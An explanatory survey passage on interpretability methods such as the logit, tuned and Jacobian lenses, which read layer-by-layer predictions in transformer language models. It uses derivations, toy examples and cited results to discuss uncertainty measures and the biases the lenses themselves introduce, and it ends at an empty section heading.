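# What a language model's layer-by-layer predictions reveal about its uncertainty and its early errors

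## What is an intermediate prediction, and how is it read?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all current language models are transformers, which represent the text as numbers and pass them through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The model's output is computed from the top layer's numbers only. But the numbers have the same format at every layer, so a researcher can take them from an earlier layer, run them through the model's final step, and get a provisional set of probabilities for the next piece of text. This set is called an intermediate prediction. Researchers use intermediate predictions to measure uncertainty at each layer and to find early wrong guesses that don't appear in the output.

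### From text to probabilities

A transformer processes text as tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then computes an update for every position in the text and adds it to the vector there. The hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer.

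Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the hidden state is a running sum, known as the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the original token vector plus the outputs of all previous layers. The paper treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and is the only way layers exchange information.

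A standard layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, associates the feed-forward block with transforming features and retrieving facts.

After the last layer, the model applies three steps. Normalisation rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns the rescaled vector into one score per token, called a logit. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that sum to one. The model does this at every position, not just at the end of the text. This confused some of the thirteen philosophy graduate students Lincroft and colleagues taught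 the technique to. Each position therefore has its own sequence of intermediate predictions from the first layer to the last, called its prediction trajectory.

### The logit lens

Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $F_k$ for whatever layer $k$ adds. In a model with $L$ layers, the final hidden state is the state at layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

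$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

(The attention block also reads other positions; the notation leaves that out.) The model's real output is the softmax of $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. To get a prediction out of layer $\ell$ alone, something has to stand in for the sum, and the simplest choice is zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens in exactly this way:

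$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

At the last layer the sum has no terms, so the lens returns the model's output exactly. At earlier layers, it gives the prediction the model would make if, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, nothing more entered the residual stream. The method requires no training and adds no parameters.

*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains that the normalisation is applied at every layer because training fits the unembedding to normalised vectors. The form of normalisation depends on the model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) lists the two usual forms, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and takes readings at two points inside each layer, one before the attention block and one before the feed-forward block. So "the prediction at layer 20" can mean slightly different things in different papers.

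In a toy model, the hidden state has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows (2, 1) for "Paris", (1, 3) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the". The prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", and after a middle layer the hidden state is (7, 1). RMSNorm, with its learned scales set to one, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry. Here that is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so the normalized state is (1.4, 0.2). The logit for "Paris" is then 2 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.0, and the other two logits are computed the same way. Later layers add (−6, 6), so the final hidden state is (1, 7).

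| | Hidden state | After normalisation | Logits (Paris, Rome, the) | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 3.0, 2.0, 1.6 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Final layer | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.8, 4.4, 1.6 | 7% | 88% | 5% |

The top token changes from "Paris" to "Rome" between the two layers. A change of this kind is a flip. Without normalisation, the middle layer's logits would be 15, 10 and 8, and "Paris" would get 99% instead of 62%, though the ranking would stay the same. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their formula for the lens, so it has to be put back to read uncertainty from the lens.

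The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the current state is not necessarily a partial answer just because the final state is the current state plus later additions. Later layers compute their additions from the current state through nonlinear functions, so nothing in the architecture guarantees that the state at layer $\ell$ points towards the eventual answer. In the toy model, the later layers produced (−6, 6) in response to (7, 1), and setting it to zero removes that response. On this view, the sum does not justify the lens, which has to be judged by its results. Belrose and colleagues add that zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement, since the later layers' average addition may be far from zero.

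The sum also does not hold in exactly this form for some recent models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, carries four parallel residual streams and mixes them at each layer, according to the developer's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model of this type, with 781 million parameters, and point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. A lens for such a model needs a rule for merging the streams before it applies the unembedding.

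### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post applied the lens to the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test passage was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3.

GPT-2's middle layers did not have to produce anything readable. The post describes a model that would do the same computation as GPT-2 but that the lens could not read. Each layer could rotate the vector in some arbitrary way before working on it, which would keep all the information but make the unembedding useless. Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Layers that add to a running sum tend to keep using the same coordinates unless training favours a change. Weight decay, a standard training penalty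 on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

The predictions improved roughly in stages. Very early layers often produced nonsense, later layers produced shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and layers after that produced better guesses, though some stages were sometimes missing. By the middle layers, the token the model would finally predict usually ranked near the top, even when the leading candidates were still in the wrong order.

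In the abstract's phrase "an autoregressive language model", the tokens split after "aut". At that point, some layers ranked "oreceptor" first, as in "autoreceptor", before later layers ranked the correct "oregressive" first. After "model with 175", an earlier layer predicted "million". The correct continuation was "billion", but GPT-2's final prediction was a comma. The first wrong guess was replaced by the right answer and the second by another wrong one, so a count of replaced guesses would not distinguish the two cases.

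Newer models give similar readings. A student of Lincroft and colleagues, looking for gender stereotypes in Llama-3.1-8B, wrote a prompt of paired words ("actor: actress" and so on) that ended in "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

Nostalgebraist read such sequences as the development of a belief, in which the lens shows what GPT "believes" after each layer. The layers refine a guess about the next token in light of the guesses being refined at other positions. More speculatively, the post suggests that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space": it turns the input into a prediction almost at once and spends the remaining layers improving it. Belrose and colleagues adopt a version of this idea, under the name iterative inference, in which each layer makes a small update to a latent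 prediction. But they object to calling the logit lens's version of the trajectory belief updating. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict in advance, and the logit lens's readings do move predictably because it consistently overrates certain tokens.

The post includes an example that doesn't fit a simple story of steady refinement. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. The information must have been somewhere in the model all along, or GPT-2 could not have copied it. When readers suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output, nostalgebraist found that "plasma" stayed strikingly well preserved at the position where it first appeared. Nostalgebraist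 warns that the lens shows only part of what is going on.

### Decoding a token, using it, and stopping there

Someone might draw three separate conclusions from the reading of "million" after "model with 175": that the token can be decoded from the hidden state at that layer, that GPT-2 used "million" on the way to its final choice, or that GPT-2 would have answered "million" if it had stopped at that layer. Most disagreements about what layer readings reveal are about which of these claims the evidence supports.

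The lens directly measures decodability. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers several times, notes that a high lens score shows that the hidden state lines up with a token under the model's own readout, but does not establish that later computation uses this alignment. A low score is also only weak evidence that the model does not use the information. In the "plasma" case, the model relied on information that the lens had ranked far down the list.

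Showing that a model uses the information in a hidden state requires an intervention, usually activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues built into their teaching tool. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt about the Eiffel Tower and saves its hidden states. The researcher then runs it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model answers "Rome". Finally, the researcher reruns the target prompt but overwrites one hidden state with the saved one from the same layer. If the answer changes to "Paris", the saved state was enough to cause that answer in the new context.

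In their demonstration on an open-weight model, the answer did move to "Paris". Yet the lens reading of the transplanted state, taken at layer 20 on the token "Tower", ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a plausible next word after "The Eiffel Tower". The reading makes more sense as information about the landmark that later positions can pick up through attention. The top-ranked token here was therefore neither the model's upcoming output at that position nor the answer the state later produced.

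The claim about stopping is the hardest to interpret because in one sense it is true by construction. Barez and colleagues define the lens as what the model would predict if computation ended at that layer, and a network cut off there and fitted with the final normalisation and unembedding would give that output. But nobody trained that shortened network, and ordinary training does not require the middle layers to produce states that the final unembedding can read. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the resulting probabilities can therefore be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and it analyses only the last ten layers.

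Training affects how well a model predicts when it stops at a middle layer. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) measures this in models with the Llama architecture by ending the run at a middle layer, using that layer's state as the output, and computing the error on held-out text. Models trained with a method meant to make the middle layers less redundant had lower error than the baseline at every middle layer. A poor early prediction may thus reflect how training distributed the work across layers, as well as how hard the text is.

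nostalgebraist's post shows that "million" can be decoded from the hidden state and, by construction, that the model would predict "million" if it stopped at that layer. The post reports no patching experiment on that hidden state, so we can't tell from the reading alone whether the later layers used "million", counteracted it or did not use it before predicting a comma.

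## Do the readings reflect the model or the tool that reads it?

The same hidden state can yield different predictions depending on the lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer one of the prompts, the model has to identify the planet Mars and then recall its colour. About halfway up the network, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens, which needs training for each model, already gave the answer, "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", and at higher layers "Mars" and then "red". All three lenses read the same hidden states, so the differences come from the lenses, and a researcher's estimate of how undecided Claude was at that depth would depend on which one they used.

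### Where the logit lens breaks down

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but not on every model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, and tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer in place. The variant helped only partly, and Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The plain lens also failed to produce plausible predictions from BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and from Meta's OPT 125M.

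In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the failure was that the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself rather than a plausible next token. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) describes the same pattern in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and attributes it to Mamba's use of one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into scores. An early hidden state that still resembles its input token therefore gives that token the highest score. Such a reading can look like a very confident prediction of the next token, although it reflects the input token.

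Belrose and colleagues also measured a bias that doesn't depend on any particular text. They averaged the probability that the lens gives to each vocabulary token over a large sample of text and did the same for the final layer. They then compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

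For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means that for tokens drawn at the rates the model itself predicts them, the lens's probabilities are too low by a factor of 16 to 32 on (geometric) average. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two EleutherAI models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The bias affects any entropy or top guess that a researcher computes from the logit lens.

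### Outlier dimensions and drifting coordinates

A few coordinates of the hidden states vary far more than the rest, and these outlier dimensions are unevenly distributed across the layers. These two properties explain much of the trouble with the readings. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of later layers.

Outliers affect the lens's readings through normalisation. Suppose the toy model from the previous section, with its middle-layer state of (7, 1), has a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores. When that coordinate is 0, "Paris" gets 68%. When it is 20, normalisation divides everything by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits, and "Paris" gets 45%. The ranking and the evidence for "Paris" haven't changed, but the lens now shows a more uncertain model. The final layer's learned scales can compensate for outliers in that layer,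 but they aren't fitted to outliers in other layers.

The other property is drift. Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B to see which coordinates tend to vary together. After they removed the two outliers, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers increased. Across models, the final layer often differed sharply from those just before it, so the unembedding may decode earlier states incorrectly.

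Now suppose the later layers of the original toy model only swap its two coordinates, on every text, so that (7, 1) becomes (1, 7). The logit lens still shows a flip from "Paris" to "Rome", but there was no wrong guess to correct, because the middle layer already had everything needed for "Rome" in a different order. The logit lens alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the later layers corrected a mistake.

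### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for both problems. It adds one trained affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) per layer, and leaves the model itself unchanged:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training can fit the vector $b_\ell$ to the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the state to the final layer's coordinates. In the toy model, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would give "Rome" a probability of 88% at the middle layer, the same as in the final output.

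Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$ averaged over text, where $p$ is the model's own final distribution. Belrose and colleagues deliberately left the actual next token out of the loss, because a probe trained on correct answers may learn things that the model has not. They start each map as the identity and train it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. Training a full set of maps takes under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

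On held-out text, the tuned lens had lower perplexity (it predicted the actual next tokens better) than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also had far lower bias and gave sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens gave none. Paulo and colleagues found the same advantage in two kinds of non-transformer model, Mamba (up to 2.8 billion parameters) and RWKV-v4 3B. In the earliest layers of Mamba-130m, however, the tuned lens still returns the input token, like the logit lens.

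A map trained on one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with only a small loss. In Pythia 12B, this loss was larger where the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78), as the drift explanation predicts. Maps also transfer between related models. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna, and on a set of assistant conversations they found no significant difference. This is only one pair of models from early 2023, so it is weak evidence that a lens can be reused after the much heavier post-training of later chat models.

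### Two causal tests

Unlike the logit lens, a trained map could learn to use patterns in the hidden state that happen to predict the output but that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues therefore tested whether their trained lens and the model depend on the same patterns.

They first searched for the direction in the hidden state whose erasure changes the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To erase a direction, they set the state's component along it to the average over a dataset. They then erased each of these directions in the model's hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction with a large effect on the lens and a small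 one on the model.

A change to the model's internal state could strongly affect both the lens's output and the model's output but in different ways, so the researchers also compared how the two outputs changed. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's content there with content from a different, randomly chosen text. If the swap raises the lens's probability for "dog", it should also raise the model's final probability for "dog". They scored how well the two changes matched with a kind of cosine similarity for probability distributions. The match improved with depth, and at every layer it was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

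These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on irrelevant patterns, but they don't show that the model uses the lens's top token as a guess. The 0.89 figure summarizes effect sizes across many directions, so a lens could reach it even if its top-ranked token at a given position played no part in what the model did next. The erasure test also changes every position in the text at once, so a direction may matter because attention carries it to other positions, not because it feeds the next-token prediction at its own position. Erasing any of the directions affected the model, including those that barely affected the lens, so the lens misses some of what the model uses.

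### What the training loss implies

The loss function also determines what the tuned lens's probabilities mean. We can work this out mathematically for an ideal lens, which has unlimited training data and can turn each hidden state into any distribution.

Write $h$ for the hidden state at one position and layer, and $P$ for the model's final distribution at that position. The state $h$ doesn't fix $P$, because later layers also bring in information from other positions, so texts that share the same $h$ can end in different outputs. The lens sees only $h$ and has to give a single distribution $q$ for all of those texts. With $H$ for entropy, its average loss on them is

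$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P\,\|\,q)\mid h\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(P)\mid h\big] \;-\; \sum_v \mathbb{E}\big[P(v)\mid h\big]\,\log_2 q(v)$$

The choice of $q$ affects only the last term. That term is the cross-entropy between the average final distribution and $q$, and it is smallest when the two are equal. So the ideal lens outputs

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[P \mid h\big]$$

which is the average of the model's final distributions over all texts that lead to this state.

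If the state carries no information about the output, this average is the model's average prediction over all text, so the ideal lens's top guesses are common tokens such as "the" or a comma. This matters for a dispute about early guesses of frequent words, because a tuned lens would show such guesses even if the model had made no guess.

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the matrix part of their tuned lens was nearly the identity, and almost all of the difference from the logit lens came from the constant vector $b_\ell$. When they removed that vector, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. They conclude that the tuned lens doesn't use its input at these depths. But the hidden state still passes through the matrix, so the result shows only that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens doesn't depend on the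 input.

Putting $q^*$ back into the loss gives the gap in entropy:

$$H(q^*) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(P)\mid h\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P\,\|\,q^*)\mid h\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

Entropy is concave, which means that an average of several distributions is at least as spread out as those distributions are on average. Suppose two equally common texts lead to the same state at layer 10. After one of them the model ends with 90% on "Paris" and 10% on "Rome", and after the other it ends with the reverse. The ideal lens at layer 10 gives 50% to each city, an entropy of 1 bit, while the final output has an entropy of 0.47 bits for each text.

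So the ideal tuned lens is on average at least as uncertain as the final layer, for any model. On a single text, it can be less uncertain. If three out of four texts with the same state end at 99% "Paris" and the fourth ends at an even split, the ideal lens gives "Paris" about 87%, an entropy of 0.56 bits, against 1 bit for the fourth text's final output. But when a study averages over many texts and finds more entropy at the middle layers than at the end, the lens's training loss guarantees at least part of that difference.

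The derivation also shows that the lens's uncertainty is about the model's own output, $P$, because the loss compares the lens with $P$ and never uses the correct answer. Suppose a model always ends up giving 95% to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Once the hidden state makes that outcome predictable, the ideal lens also gives 95% to "Sydney", with low entropy. Low entropy in a tuned lens therefore means that the model's output is predictable. It can indicate whether that output is correct only to the extent that the final output itself does.

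A real tuned lens only approximates an ideal one, because an affine map can't represent every function of the hidden state and training stops after a finite number of steps. A real lens can therefore break the inequality. If the hidden state already determined the output, an ideal lens would give that output immediately, no matter how many layers the model needed to compute it, but an affine map usually can't. High entropy in a real tuned lens may thus mean that relevant information hasn't reached this position yet, or that it is there in a form an affine map can't decode.

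### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens predicts the model's final output, so it is poor at finding intermediate steps. If the hidden state contains "Mars" and "Mars" reliably leads to "red", the best prediction is "red". Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens to show intermediate steps such as "Mars".

They begin with a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the later layers and shifts the final hidden state at that position and at every position after it. For very small changes the shift is proportional to the change, and the matrix that relates the two is called the Jacobian. A Jacobian from a single text mixes the general effect of a state with the particular use that this text makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over positions and over a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each:

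$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this method is the logit lens. In the toy model whose later layers swap the two coordinates, $J_\ell$ is that swap, and the reading at the middle layer is "Rome". Fitting the matrices takes extra computation, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that each reading then takes a single matrix multiplication.

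The average covers both the current position and later ones, so the top tokens are words that the state tends to make the model say now or later, and they may not be candidates for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out an unrelated sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively higher layers, and switched to the rest of the word only in the last few layers. Here "nine" is a step in the arithmetic, so it shouldn't be counted as an early wrong guess that later layers corrected. A 60% share for "nine" in such a reading also wouldn't mean a 60% chance of any particular event, because no step in the lens's construction matches its probabilities to how often things happen.

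It is less obvious why averaged derivatives behave so differently from a trained linear map. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, attributes this to what each method estimates. A regression gives the best prediction of the final layer when the model is representing basketball, including everything that usually follows from basketball. A derivative gives the effect of representing basketball very slightly more strongly, a change too small to set off further processing.

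But *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that if hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the averaged Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best least-squares fit from the hidden state to the average of the current and later final states. The review's distinction must therefore rest on how far real hidden states are from Gaussian, or on other differences between the lenses, rather than on a general difference between derivatives and regressions. The tuned lens has a constant term, uses a different loss, and targets only the next token. The last difference seems to matter a good deal. The review points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in Anthropic's own tests.

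Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from replacing the later layers with a linear map and from non-Gaussian states both grew with distance from the output. This could explain why the Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise in early layers.

### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. To answer each prompt, the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers checked how highly each lens ranked that concept at any layer. They separately measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token distribution.

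| Lens | Stand-in for the later layers | Finding the unstated concept | Matching the model's next-token output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Close behind the Jacobian lens on two sets, well behind on four | In between at most depths |
| Tuned lens | Affine map trained on the final output | Worst overall | Best at every depth |
| Jacobian lens | Averaged derivative | Best on all six sets | Worst at most depths |

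The tuned lens did worst on two sets where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break. This follows from the derivation, since a lens that forecasts the output should forecast that token. The Jacobian lens also did better in interventions. On the two-step questions, removing its direction for the unstated concept from the hidden states changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction of either other lens. Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens the least useful of the three for inspecting internal computation. It is still preferable for finding out what the model is about to output and how predictable that output is.

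How much the lenses agree with one another also depends on depth. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, any two of them rarely shared top tokens. From about 60% of the way up, the logit lens agreed more with the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens continued to differ from both. In the last few layers, all three gave the model's next token. Agreement near the top is a weak check on the readings, because all three lenses are bound to converge on the output there.

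Other groups have found that which lens works better depends on the model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) used lenses to read image patches that an adapter had fed into a language model. On pictures of cats, the logit lens wrongly ranked "dog" above "cat" until about layer 45, apparently because it is biased towards the word "dog" in general, while the Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer. In three Qwen models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens worked better in late layers. In Minerva-7B, the choice of lens made little difference. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for prompts on which the model suppresses a token that it has internally. In the upper-middle layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21.

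The result least favourable to the Jacobian lens comes from GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the model's eventual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness at next-token prediction, so this part is not really a failed replication. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The author fitted it on only 30 to 150 sequences, but that may not be the reason, because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the other lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the Jacobian lens may have little to offer in models that small.

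An early layer may hold information even where the Jacobian lens returns noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces a variant, the R-lens, that modifies the derivative. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant so that errors build up less on the way back through the layers. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi comes from, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the ordinary Jacobian lens. The R-lens gave no improvement on the smallest models tested and the most improvement on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. So at least some of the early noise came from the tool. The improvement may not matter much for measuring uncertainty, since *U-Space* (2026) tried both lenses on an uncertainty task and the R-lens did no better in the early layers.

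Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, copies the hidden state into a different prompt instead of applying a linear map to it. The prompt may, for instance, consist of words that are each repeated after an arrow. The model continues from there, and its own layers turn the state into text, which can be longer than one token. But those layers do new computation, so the answer depends on the prompt the researcher picks and may contain conclusions the model did not reach in the original run.

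### Information that the logit lens does not display

All of these lenses except Patchscopes can show only single vocabulary tokens. Researchers can look for other kinds of content with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled hidden states. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used both probes and the logit lens on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open 32-layer model that correctly answers about 97% of additions with one to six digits. The prompts had the form "Calculate: num1+num2 =", and all readings came from the last position before the answer.

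The probes for the sum reached nearly 100% accuracy from layer 19 onwards, and probes for whether a column of digits produces a carry did so at about the same layer. The logit lens showed the answer later. In 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers, it first ranked the correct sum at the top between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. To a researcher using only the logit lens, the model would seem to lack the answer in at least four layers where a probe could already detect it.

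That gap probably overstates how many layers the model has the finished answer before the logit lens shows it. Each probe for the sum had to choose only among numbers in a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, whereas the logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary. When Yan trained probes to identify each digit of the sum separately, they became reliably accurate only after about layer 28, close to where the logit lens finds the answer. The probes also train on correct labels, so they may do a little of the arithmetic themselves. The study's formula for the logit lens also leaves out the final normalisation, whose learned scales can change which token ranks first.

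The result for carries is harder to dismiss. A probe for a carry makes a yes-or-no choice on examples split evenly between the two answers, and by layer 19 it is almost always right. The model needs the carry to compute the sum, but the carry is not a token it is about to output, so the logit lens has no token to rank for it. At layer 19 the lens shows wrong or irrelevant tokens, even though a probe can read a correct intermediate result from the same state.

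## How uncertain is the model at each layer, and can that confidence be trusted?

To track uncertainty across layers, researchers have to reduce the tens of thousands of probabilities in each intermediate prediction to one number, and the usual ways of doing this can give different results for which layer is least certain. Even a well-chosen number may be misleading, because in several models some layers are right much less than 90% of the time when they assign 90% probability to their answers.

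### Measures of uncertainty

The intermediate prediction at layer $\ell$ gives each token $v$ a probability $p_\ell(v)$. The most direct measure of uncertainty is $p_\ell(y)$, the probability of the correct token $y$. A cruder one is the rank of $y$, which is one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability. Both require the correct answer, so researchers can't use them to measure uncertainty on questions whose answers they don't know.

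Entropy needs only the distribution itself:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\,\log_2 p_\ell(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. On multiple-choice questions, researchers often keep only the probabilities of the answer letters, divide them by their total, and compute the entropy of the result. With four options, the maximum is then 2 bits.

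The margin is the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, $p_\ell(v_1) - p_\ell(v_2)$. The divergence from the final distribution, $D_{KL}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell)$, measures how far a layer's prediction is from the model's final output. A layer can be confident and still have a high divergence if it favors a token that the model later drops.

Suppose a model with six layers answers a question with options A to D, and the correct answer is C:

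| Layer | A | B | C | D | Rank of C | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Divergence from final (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | tied | 2.00 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2 | .40 | .25 | .20 | .15 | 3 | 1.90 | .15 | 1.33 |
| 3 | .45 | .10 | .40 | .05 | 2 | 1.60 | .05 | 0.58 |
| 4 | .25 | .05 | .65 | .05 | 1 | 1.34 | .40 | 0.13 |
| 5 | .05 | .02 | .92 | .01 | 1 | 0.51 | .87 | 0.06 |
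| 6 | .10 | .04 | .83 | .03 | 1 | 0.89 | .73 | 0 |

Entropy is highest at layer 1, where the margin is also zero because all the options are equally likely. Once the options separate, the margin is smallest at layer 3, where A and C are almost equally likely and the other two options have very little probability. The divergence is largest at layer 2, where C has lost probability to A. A researcher could call any of these layers the "least decided", depending on whether that means the model has no preference, is split between two answers, or is furthest from its eventual answer.

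The choice between the whole vocabulary and the answer letters can matter even more. If the letters together hold a share $m$ of the probability, the entropy over the vocabulary splits into three parts:

$$H_{\text{vocab}} = h(m) + m\,H_{\text{letters}} + (1-m)\,H_{\text{other}}$$

where $h(m)$ is the entropy of the split between letters and everything else. Take layer 3 of the example, with its 1.60 bits over the letters. Suppose that the letters hold only 10% of the total and that the rest is spread evenly over 1,024 other tokens. The entropy over the vocabulary is then 9.6 bits. If a later layer raises the letters' share to 99% and leaves the contest between A and C exactly as it was, the entropy falls to 1.8 bits. A plot would show a dramatic loss of uncertainty, but all of it would come from the prediction that a letter comes next.

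### Why a poor lens makes a model look undecided

A hidden state whose coordinates differ from those of the final layer can have high entropy under the logit lens even if it contains a definite answer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an arbitrary vector is nearly perpendicular to almost every row of the unembedding, so its logits are close together. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so it then spreads the probability over many tokens.

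Outlier dimensions have a similar effect because they shrink the logits through normalisation. Halving every logit at layer 5 of the example would lower the reading for C from 92% to 67% and raise the entropy from 0.51 to 1.40 bits, so layer 5 would look less certain than layer 4.

A bad lens can also err in the other direction. In BLOOM, for example, the logit lens often ranks the input token first. A tuned lens is biased too, because its training loss makes an ideal one at least as uncertain, on average, as the final layer. So an entropy curve alone doesn't distinguish the model's uncertainty from error introduced by the lens.

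### Where uncertainty peaks in real models

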